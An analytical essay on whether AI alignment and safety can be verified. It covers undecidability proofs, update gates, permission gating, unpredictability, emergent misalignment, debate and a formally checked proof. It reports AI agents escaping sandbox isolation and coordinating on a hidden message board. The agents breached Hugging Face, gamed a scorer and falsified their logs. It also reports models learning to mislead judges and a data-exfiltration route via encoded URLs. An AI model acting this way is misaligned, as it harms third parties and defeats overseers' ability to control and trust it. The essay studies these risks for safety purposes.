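A safety check covers a system only as it is when the check is done. The developer may later replace the system, and a system engaged in recursive self-improvement would replace itself. Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. Some programs keep their safety status under the rule and others don't, so Rice's theorem applies again, and no procedure can tell in advance whether a change will preserve safety. He concludes that developers can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general.

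This argument has a gap because the theorem covers all programs, including those that are unsafe to begin with, whereas a developer would start from a program already known to be safe. The difference matters in Gumbau Mezquita's own example, where a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and the modification removes every output but one. This makes every safe program unsafe, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe can predict, without any calculation, that the modified version will be unsafe.

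A different rule for self-modification would repair the argument. Suppose each starting program only prints the text of some other program, and the modification makes it run that other program and do harm once that program finishes. All the starting programs are safe, but predicting whether the next version will be safe means solving the halting problem. Some ways of self-modifying therefore defeat every general method of prediction. Others don't, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem need not apply if developers limit a system to a small set of permitted changes. His claim that an unchanging system must be narrow follows from how he defines "narrow", which would include a model with fixed weights that could write software, prove theorems and practise law.

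He also argues that a second AI could not solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor able to represent everything the first system might do would be just as hard to certify. A third AI supervising the second would be equally hard to certify. This argument assumes that the supervisor has to work out the system's behaviour for itself. It might only have to check a proof or judge a debate between two systems, which can take much less ability.

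Gumbau Mezquita's result about tests is closer to what developers do. If a checker sees only how a system behaves on a finite list of cases, somebody could construct a series of systems that pass every test at every stage and misbehave on every other case. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar when their software recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. The result doesn't apply to checkers that can examine the program itself, and an inspector who had read Volkswagen's software might have found the trick. Gumbau Mezquita says that no theorem can settle whether a particular system will fail in this way. He also points out that a modified system acts unchecked if it starts work before the check is finished. Developers can avoid this by waiting, but a less careful competitor would save that time.

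*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies the automatic gate that decides whether to accept an update, such as a set of tests or a model that reviews code. An ideal gate would accept every real improvement and reject every other update. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can do this for every possible update.

The proof uses Turing's trick. Suppose the current program prints 0, and an update counts as an improvement if it prints 1. An update could run the gate on its own code, then print 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts this update, it lets through something that isn't an improvement, and if it rejects the update, it blocks a real improvement. This is an extreme version of a familiar problem, in which a model learns what its reviewer likes and tailors its output to match.

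Some obvious remedies fail. Making the gate's decisions unpredictable by having it flip coins doesn't help, even if we tolerate errors in up to a third of cases. Somebody could work through every possible sequence of flips and take the more likely verdict, which would give the perfect gate that cannot exist. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the awkward update harder to write, but the update still exists. Nor does it help to require only that a search procedure find one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one.

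Moser and colleagues restore the guarantees by fixing the time allowed for each test and the number of proposals the gate considers. The gate can then test every proposal and pick one that scores higher than the current program. The awkward update no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than a test allows.

The restored guarantee covers only the score measured within the time limit. In a simple case of their construction, a program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for any of them to count, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. The first update makes it fast on one task and wrong on another, which raises the measured score to 1 and lowers the true score to 9. After five such updates, all of which pass the gate, both scores are 5 and the program has lost half its ability. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally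 repeating the tests with a longer limit.

This seems more relevant to developers than the impossibility theorem, because it requires only a measure that leaves something out, not self-reference or deception. Moser and colleagues also point out that their theorems apply only to fully automatic gates, not to gates that consult a person. That is because their model does not include people, and it is not evidence that a person would judge the updates correctly.

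### Designing systems for checking

If nobody can check arbitrary programs, developers could try to build systems that are easy to check. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026), whose author works for a company called Mashin, proposes checking the actions a system requests instead of analysing its program. The program can perform any computation but cannot act directly. To send an email or look something up in a database, it has to issue a request in a fixed format, and a gate compares the request with a list of permissions. Deciding whether a request has the right permission is easy, however complicated the program behind it. Operating systems already handle ordinary software in much the same way.

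McCann gives the example of an AI agent whose outgoing emails go through a filter for sensitive information. The agent gets sensitive data from a database, encodes it in a web address, and opens the address with its browsing tool, which the filter doesn't cover. In McCann's design, the request to open the address would also have to pass the gate, but it isn't clear that the gate would stop it. If the agent has permission to browse, an address with a secret encoded in it may look like any other. McCann acknowledges that a system with a bad policy will carry it out. So the design offers a form of control but does nothing for alignment. It also depends on the overseer knowing which requests are harmful, which becomes harder as the capability gap between the AI and the overseer widens.

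According to Gumbau Mezquita, who disagrees with it, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo et al., 2025) proposes restricting advanced AI to finite systems that are guaranteed to halt, because one could in principle check such a system exhaustively. He objects, based on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, that exhaustive checking would work for a single system but not for every system it might turn into.

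A simpler objection is that halting is easy to guarantee. A language model computes each fragment of text with a fixed number of multiplications and additions, so that computation always finishes, and developers can limit how many fragments the model produces. Apart from the tools they operate, current models are therefore already machines that halt, yet nobody can prove that any of them is aligned. Checking every possible input is infeasible even for very short inputs. A 40-character message, at eight bits per character, can take about 2 × 10^96 forms, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

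Proofs can handle such numbers because a single argument can cover infinitely many cases. For example, we can prove that a sorting program works without testing it on every list. Engineers do this by building software from parts with known purposes, then proving something about each part and how it fits with the others. A trained network does not have parts of that kind. Training, rather than an engineer, set the billions of numbers it multiplies. We can prove that each multiplication is correct, but we can't infer from this whether the model will deceive anybody. Further training also changes the numbers, so a proof about the old network may not hold for the new one.

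It is also unclear what the proof would have to show. In the harm-checker argument, harm is a labelled operation in a programming language, whereas a real email can be a kindness or a fraud depending on who receives it and what the facts are. Alfonseca and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that someone could write perfect rules in a precise language. For an actual developer, that may be harder than any problem the theorems describe.

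One way forward might be to use networks without trusting them. A network could propose a conventional program, or an update to one, along with a proof that it meets a specification. A small, fixed program could then check the proof, though somebody would still have to write the specification. Jürgen Schmidhuber described a machine of this kind in 2003, which rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the change is worthwhile. Moser and colleagues note that such a check never accepts a false improvement if the proof system is sound, but misses infinitely many real ones.

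These difficulties are good evidence that developers can't verify alignment with known methods. They don't show that no method could, and a system may be aligned even if nobody can verify that it is.

### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy's case doesn't depend on any one theorem. *On Controllability of AI* also concludes that "boxing", or keeping an AI in an isolated environment, is unlikely to work with powerful systems. He has argued separately that people could not predict what a superintelligence would do. His best-known comparison is with perpetual motion. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the premises of this argument from his interview on Lex Fridman's podcast, so their wording is not his.

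The argument's opening premises are that perpetual motion machines are physically impossible and that controlling a superintelligence forever would be like building a "perpetual safety machine". Perpetual motion would violate the laws of thermodynamics, but nobody knows of a similar law about safety. The comparison therefore proves nothing by itself, and the remaining premises have to show that permanent control is impossible.

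One of Yampolskiy's arguments is that guaranteeing permanent safety would mean writing the most complex software ever without a single bug, and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. The language models supplied a premise he leaves unstated, that nobody has managed this with any complex software. The premise is probably true. But developers would have to avoid only the bugs that lead to catastrophe. A fault in an airliner's entertainment system, for example, doesn't bring down the aeroplane. The lack of a precedent shows only that writing software without bugs is hard, which few people dispute.

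Yampolskiy also says that formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it, especially when a system modifies itself. This is true, but engineers can't be certain about bridges either. A stronger premise is that such a system could store part of its code elsewhere in its environment. A proof about the program would then cover only part of what determines the system's behaviour. Developers could try to prevent this by limiting where the system can write, but that would be difficult for an agent with internet access.

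The most important premise is that there is no second chance. People can recover from most computer security failures, but not from extinction. If the risk of a fatal failure is 1% a year, the risk over a century is about 63%, and any constant risk, however small, makes failure almost certain eventually. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%. So permanent safety isn't impossible in the way perpetual motion is, if the risk can fall fast enough. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to go on learning, modifying themselves and encountering malicious people, which is a reason to doubt that the risk will fall, but this is a forecast that evidence could count against.

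Yampolskiy may well be right that nobody can *guarantee* that AI will be permanently safe. Nobody can guarantee that for a nuclear power station either, and people who disagree about building them argue about the size of the risk. The case for treating AI differently depends on how large the risk is and how much worse a failure would be.

Others have tried to derive the conclusion from definitions alone. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, argues that a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human, that anyone who limits what it can do must be at least as intelligent as it is, and that human control of it is therefore a contradiction. The second premise is doubtful. Rudnick himself describes a parasitic fungus that takes over an ant's muscles and makes it climb a plant and bite a leaf, although the fungus is less intelligent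 than the ant. He answers that his premise applies only to superintelligences, which avoids the counterexample, but it is unclear why they should be an exception. Anyone who installs a computer with a fixed amount of memory limits what any program on it can do, however intelligent the program is.

### Does an aligned superintelligence exist in principle?

Some people have tried to prove that alignment is possible. An argument that has circulated online starts from the best outcome that any group of humans could bring about by speaking, typing and moving their hands. Over any limited period, the group could face only finitely many distinguishable situations, so in principle somebody could write down the best response to each one in an enormous table. A program that looked up its responses in the table would do as well as the best possible group of humans, so at least one possible program would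 bring about that outcome.

As an argument about logic, this seems mostly right, but it proves less than it appears to. The table copies what an ideal group of humans would do, which isn't obviously superintelligence. The argument's defenders reply that anything that reaches the best outcome deserves the name, but that comes close to making the conclusion true by definition. The argument also assumes that there is a best outcome, even though people's preferences conflict. And the table could not physically exist, since even a separate entry for every 40-character message would need far more atoms than the observable universe contains. A real system would have to compress the table into something that fits in a building and answers in time, and the proof doesn't show that this is possible.

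A more practical version starts from machines that imitate particular people so closely that no feasible test lasting, say, a year could tell them apart. With such machines, somebody could staff a vast organisation with copies of trustworthy people, and it could be far more capable than any individual. This is at least something people could try to build. But passing a year-long test doesn't guarantee how the machines will behave in the second year, and organisations full of decent people sometimes do things that none of their members would have chosen.

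Undecidability theorems can't show that alignment is impossible. Rice's theorem applies only when some programs have a property and others lack it. If no program could be an aligned superintelligence, a checker that always answered "no" would always be right, so the question "is this program an aligned superintelligence?" would be decidable. The question is therefore undecidable only if aligned superintelligences are possible. The theorem doesn't show that they are possible, either.

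If such programs exist, developers still have to find one. Training searches through possible networks by following the judge's scores, and the existence argument gives no reason to think that this search ends at an aligned network rather than one that merely scores well. Developers also have to recognise an aligned network when they find it. For any aligned system, there is another that behaves identically in every tested case but differently in some untested one, so overseers who rely on tests alone would have the same evidence about both.

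## Can a system be trusted if its actions cannot be predicted?

Overseers who can't prove that a system is safe might still trust it if they could predict its actions. Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that they couldn't do this with a superintelligence. A person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions herself, so she would be as intelligent as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions. He concludes that completely safe AI will always be impossible, and he repeats the proof in *On Controllability of AI* as part of his case against controllability.

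The proof assumes that anyone who can predict a decision could have reached it unaided. But someone who runs a copy of a chess program can predict the original's next move and still play chess badly. The proof is more convincing when a person has only her own understanding to rely on. Even then, it doesn't follow that the system is unsafe, because people trust many things whose exact behaviour they can't predict. Yampolskiy himself accepts that people can make better-than-chance statistical predictions about a superintelligence, and that they can make AI safer.

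How useful such predictions are to an overseer depends on why the system is hard to predict. It may be more skilled than she is. It may be so sensitive that tiny differences in its circumstances change what it does. There may be no quicker way to learn its output than to run it. Or it may have many parts that are easy to predict separately but interact in ways nobody planned.

### A better player

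The novelist Vernor Vinge once tried to write about a person with amplified intelligence, but the editor John Campbell rejected the attempt, saying that nobody could write such a story. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play equally well by making them. Its programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they built it to play better than they did. They still knew that it would try to win, and they could predict a game's result better than the moves that led to it.

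In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he confidently expects to arrive. He needs to know only that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city.

The unpredictability of a capable system is different from randomness. Arbital describes a player who picks moves at random, using whatever probabilities an opponent assigns to Deep Blue's moves. In any given position, the opponent has the same expectations about either player's next move, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat the random player. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she assumes that she has missed something and that her position is worse than she realised. If the random player made the same move, she would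 think her chances had improved.

An overseer therefore has no reason to distrust a system for its superior skill if she knows what it is trying to do. If it is trying to do something she doesn't want, its skill makes the bad result more likely. In chess the rules set the goal, and Yudkowsky's friend has told him where they are going. But an overseer has to infer a trained model's goals from behaviour that she may not be able to judge.

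We can know a system's goal without knowing how it will pursue it. Yampolskiy points out that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and he thinks the great majority are unsafe. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport. He can predict that they will get there, but he can't tell from his model of the journey whether his friend will run over a pedestrian on the way. He relies on his friend caring about more than the flight to prevent that.

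### Errors that double

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, uses pinball as an example. Each time the ball hits a round bumper, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, which is enough for an uncertainty the size of an atom to grow to the size of a bumper.

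Better measurement helps surprisingly little. If an error starts at size *e* and doubles every *d* days, it reaches the largest tolerable size *L* after

*d* × log₂(*L* / *e*) days

If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more accurately adds about 10 days to the forecast (log₂(1,000) ≈ 10), and measuring a million times more accurately adds only 20. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates that errors in AI weather models double every 1.5 to 2.3 days. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement would add 15 to 23 days. The real gain is probably smaller, because errors in small features of the atmosphere grow faster than errors in large ones.

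The limits of prediction are easy to misjudge. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, write that after about 10 days, weather simulations do worse than guessing from historical records. But *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports skilful hindcasts, or forecasts of weather that had already happened, up to at least 33 days ahead, after an optimisation procedure adjusted the starting conditions. Because these were hindcasts, and the adjustments helped less in a second weather model, the results don't show that anyone could make such a forecast in advance.

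Chaos limits an AI's predictions as well as its overseer's. Heninger and Johnson suggest that if some human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people precisely over long periods. This is only slightly reassuring. A reader of *You can't predict a game of pinball* objected that control usually means avoiding situations that require a genius. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also argues that these limits wouldn't stop an AI from outsmarting humanity.

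Language models seem to have a similar sensitivity. *Chaos in reason* (2026) compares pairs of nearly identical runs of models that write out their reasoning. At first the models' internal states move closer together, because both runs are producing the same text. Once the runs produce different fragments of text, they quickly diverge. The evidence is only qualitative, because text comes in separate fragments, which prevents a robust overall estimate of how fast differences grow. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists how fast an early error grows during generation as unmeasured. An overseer therefore can't calculate, as a weather forecaster can, how long her predictions will hold.

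An overseer can run the model many times and see how often it misbehaves, just as a climatologist can describe a typical July without predicting the weather on the 14th. Heninger and Johnson warn that this doesn't work for every chaotic system, because in some the statistics themselves change unpredictably. An AI that keeps learning, or that faces situations unlike those in its tests, could well be such a system.

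### When there is no shortcut

An astronomer can work out where a planet will be in a hundred years without calculating its position on every day in between. The physicist Stephen Wolfram claims that many processes allow no such shortcut, so the only way to find out what they will do is to carry out every step. He calls this computational irreducibility. His best-known example is Rule 30, which starts with a single black cell in a row of white ones and repeatedly recolours each cell according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Although the rule fits on one line, the pattern it produces soon looks random.

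Yampolskiy cites this claim alongside Rice's theorem as a limit on predicting programs. It is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because it rules out predicting the result *faster* than the process itself produces it, and an overseer may not need to do that. She can run a copy of the system in isolation and watch what it does before she lets the original act. If the copy takes a week to produce a plan, she has to wait a week, which adds to the alignment tax. A harder problem is that the copy must receive the same inputs as the original. An AI that negotiates with strangers will respond to what they say, and she can't simulate the strangers to find out what that will be.

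There may also be a shortcut to predicting the facts that matter about a system, even when there is none for predicting its details. Yampolskiy reports that Israeli and Goldenfeld studied systems like Wolfram's and found that some irreducible ones become predictable at a coarser level of description. Similarly, we can predict the temperature of a cup of tea without following its molecules. But safety may sometimes depend on the details. Whether a contract ruins somebody can depend on a single clause, and a summary of the system's general behaviour might leave that clause out.

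### Accidents that nobody's mistake explains

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that such accidents should be expected occasionally in systems whose parts interact in ways that designers and operators don't foresee, and which are so tightly coupled that one failure leads to the next before anybody has worked out what is happening.

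Testing each part separately won't reveal the risk of such an accident. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest, as the panel light did. Perrow's theory suggests leaving slack between the parts so that people have time to intervene, and giving up some technologies where they can't. For AI, it implies that a developer could test one agent thoroughly and learn little about how a thousand of them would behave on a shared network.

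### Steering without predicting

Engineers routinely manage things they can't predict. A reader who replied to Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a thermostat set to 20°C lets him predict a room's temperature indefinitely, though he can't say when the heating will come on. The X-29, an experimental American jet of the 1980s, was too unstable for a pilot to fly unaided, so computers measured its motion and corrected it up to 40 times a second, without forecasting gusts.

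A simple model shows why this works. Suppose that any deviation from the desired course grows by a factor *a* between one correction and the next, that new disturbances add at most *w* in that time, and that each correction removes a fraction *c* of the deviation. The deviation before the next correction is then at most

*a*(1 − *c*) × (the previous deviation) + *w*

If *a* is 2 and *c* is 0.75, only half of the previous deviation carries over, so a deviation that starts below 2*w* stays below 2*w*. Calculating this limit requires knowing how large the disturbances can get, but not which ones will occur.

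The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* takes a similarly practical view of AI as a tool that people can keep under control without technical breakthroughs. Engineers can also limit what a system can reach, so that even its worst behaviour does little damage. Human control and limited access together seem a good answer to the claim that an unpredictable system can't be safe, but the model also shows what that answer depends on.

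If the deviation grows fourfold between corrections instead of doubling, *a*(1 − *c*) equals 1. The old deviation then no longer shrinks, and repeated pushes in the same direction add up without limit. A correction that was adequate for a slower system therefore fails for one twice as fast. An irreversible error, such as publishing a password, is worse because *c* is zero and responding faster doesn't help.

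The model also depends on an accurate gauge. Turbulence doesn't learn which instruments the pilot is watching, but a trained system may find it easier to change the reading than to change what the reading is supposed to measure. Someone must also be able to state the desired course. A sensor can check whether a plane is within two degrees of level, but no sensor measures whether an adviser is undermining its client's interests.

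### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Further training is one of the main ways developers correct a model, and its effects can also be hard to predict. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

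The flawed code alone doesn't explain this. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the resulting model showed almost no such misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues also trained a version to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. Its broader misalignment also appeared only with the trigger, so an overseer who didn't know about the trigger could have tested the model and found nothing wrong.

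Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They found it in models with as few as half a billion parameters, so it isn't limited to GPT-4o or to training on code. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, but researchers chose the questions to bring out the problem, so this figure doesn't show how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

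Researchers now understand the effect somewhat better. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity as it read a test question, recorded before the narrow training, could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. The training also changed the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training examples and on the unrelated questions. When they varied the learning schedule, they found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. A correction that fixes the behaviour developers are measuring may also alter behaviour they aren't measuring, so they need to test much more than what they meant to change.

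### Do capable models fail randomly or systematically?

A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy has a different fault from one that gives a new number every time. Averaging many readings corrects only the erratic scale. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply this distinction to the mistakes of AI models, using the formula

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. A model that skilfully pursued the wrong goal would have a large bias. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

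Hägele and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and models from the Qwen3 family at least 30 times on each question. The tasks included multiple-choice science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions take longer, which alone might explain this result, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had similar accuracy but were substantially more incoherent.

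The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, networks learned to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Increasing their size reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

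Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. This would be partly good news for overseers, because averaging can reduce inconsistent errors. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, as the theory predicts. But averaging requires repeated attempts, so overseers can't rely on it for actions that can't be undone.

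There are three reasons to be careful with the conclusion. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.05 for each. Incoherence rises from 25% to 50%, although the larger model's answers vary less. More importantly, the tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues think the models' training objectives matched them reasonably well. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improve. An overseer is in that situation when she can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one. The models also date from 2025, and those of late 2026 can work coherently for much longer.

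### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the attack grew out of a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. But the agents shared a software service, and they found ways to leave messages there and get online through it.

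METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the main message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack. They divided up the work and assigned tasks to one another, and some risked failing their own tests to get information for the group.

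Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents soon found a way to produce the required answers without doing the work, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

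Several of the agents' written thoughts show how the group changed individuals' behaviour. One agent paused after noting that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI believes the agents began communicating without authorisation because they generalised from training in which agents were supposed to cooperate. If so, this is another case of training having effects beyond its intended task.

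Perrow's theory only partly fits the incident. It fits in that a shared service connected agents that were supposed to be separate, and the result surprised the people in charge. But the agents also found a way around a repair, which a faulty part such as a stuck valve doesn't do. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and by 8 July the agents had made a new message board.

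The incident also doesn't look much like random error. Hundreds of agents worked for days on fooling the scorer, although they got in one another's way and OpenAI says the swarm was not perfectly coherent. OpenAI found that training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, so this may be the kind of bias that Hägele and colleagues expect when developers reward the wrong thing. But this is only one incident, and the evidence is limited because METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

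The record of correcting AI systems when they misbehave is poor. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. An internal team noticed the models' messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers. The records of the agents' actions weren't entirely reliable either. Agents had researched how to falsify them, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

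Yet OpenAI might have stopped the attack without predicting it. The company had not applied its usual safeguards to these tests. It says the monitors it now uses to read models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from the incident. It has also introduced a rule that, after the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A 30-minute limit would have been fast enough for an attack that took days to develop, if the alert had come early, but it would be too slow for an agent acting on a six-minute deadline.

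## Can weaker overseers judge and train a stronger system?

An overseer may be able to judge a system's work even without being able to prove that the system is safe or predict what it will do. Few people can say offhand which two whole numbers multiply to give 9,991, but anyone can confirm that 97 × 103 does. Whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve is a major open question in mathematics, known as P versus NP, and most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. If judging an AI's work were always as easy as multiplying two numbers, a weak overseer could accurately score a much stronger system and use those scores to train it.

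Multiplication is a good test because it checks the whole answer. Running a program on a few inputs, by contrast, shows only that it works on those inputs. To rule out a hidden security flaw, a reviewer has to check the whole program for something its author needed to put in only one place. There may be no way to test a twenty-year economic plan until the twenty years are over.

### A proof that nobody has read in full

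The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, shows how well checking can work under the best conditions. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026, having developed it with an internal version of the company's Claude model. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports his account that he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. He published no conventional paper, but released the proof as about 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

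A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. They gave four grounds in a joint statement, reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026). Experts had already vetted Mathlib's formal wording of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that his final theorem matched Mathlib's wording exactly. Several checking programs, written in different languages, accepted the proof.

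On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines. It has 113,000 lines with comments and blank lines included, according to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Volunteers who tried to shorten the original by deleting unused code had removed only about 8%. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version the next day and found no errors. His explanation of the ideas behind the proof is 265 pages long and still incomplete. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize.

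Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with long computer calculations. Referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* reviewed it for years but could not certify all of it, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, and Hales turned to computer checking.

Lean can do better because the part that matters, its kernel, is a small program that accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms. The kernel could have bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that several people have written versions of it in different languages, which are unlikely to share a bug. For two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, there is also a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided set theory is sound. The checks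 ran on an exported copy of the proof that could not execute code, in case the original contained something malicious. Undecidability wasn't an obstacle, because Claude had supplied the proof and the checkers only had to check it.

For an overseer, the main value of this arrangement is that the verdict doesn't depend on the author's honesty. A false proof would have failed even if Claude had been trying to deceive everyone. People had to understand only the statement at the end, which is far shorter than the proof, but that statement still needs careful checking. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is easy to write a complicated-looking statement, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis", and prove something quite different.

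Most of what people want from AI has no formal statement that a proof checker could assess. Suppose a superintelligence proposes a reform of a country's hospitals. Somebody would first have to define "good for patients" in a formal language and supply axioms about how patients, doctors and budgets behave. If the axioms left out the nurses who would resign, the checker would accept a valid proof that the reform works, and the reform would fail. People would still have to judge the definition and the axioms without the checker's help.

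Without a formal test, overseers rely on whether an answer convinces them. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that people could once recognize poor mathematicians by their bad writing, but that AI arguments "will always look convincing", right or wrong. Training can make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval and then asked people with limited time to judge the answers. The models became better at convincing people but not at the tasks, although nobody had trained them to deceive. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for questions about a long text and by 18% for programming problems.

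### Debate

If one system can mislead a judge, a second system of equal ability might expose it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), when all three were at OpenAI. It works as follows:

1. An overseer asks a question, and two copies of a model take opposite sides.
2. They take turns making short statements, and each can attack what the other has said.
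3. The overseer reads the exchange and decides who won.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser.

The overseer doesn't need to follow the whole argument, because the debaters can narrow it down to the point where they disagree. Suppose one debater claims to have added up 1,024 figures and the other says the total is wrong. The second debater asks for the subtotal after 512 figures. If she accepts it, the mistake must be in the second half, and if she rejects it, there is a mistake in the first. They then split that half in the same way. After ten halvings, or twenty for a million figures, a single addition is left, which the overseer can check.

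The complexity theory behind debate generalises this example. A judge with a reasonable amount of time who receives a single answer with supporting evidence can settle questions in the class NP, where a short piece of evidence is enough. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that a debate between perfect players lets the same judge settle every question in PSPACE, the class a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

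A board game shows where the extra power comes from. Proving that White can force a win might require a written reply to every possible sequence of Black's moves, and there could be too many to write down. But if two perfect players play the game, the judge only has to watch that one game. Black will choose the moves that give White the most trouble, so if White still wins, White can win whatever Black plays.

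The theorem requires perfect players, and for the hardest questions in PSPACE, perfect play could take longer than the age of the universe. It also requires the judge to get the last small question right. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) later weakened the first requirement. In their version, an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent who can do vastly more, if people could settle the question by a long but feasible series of judgments.

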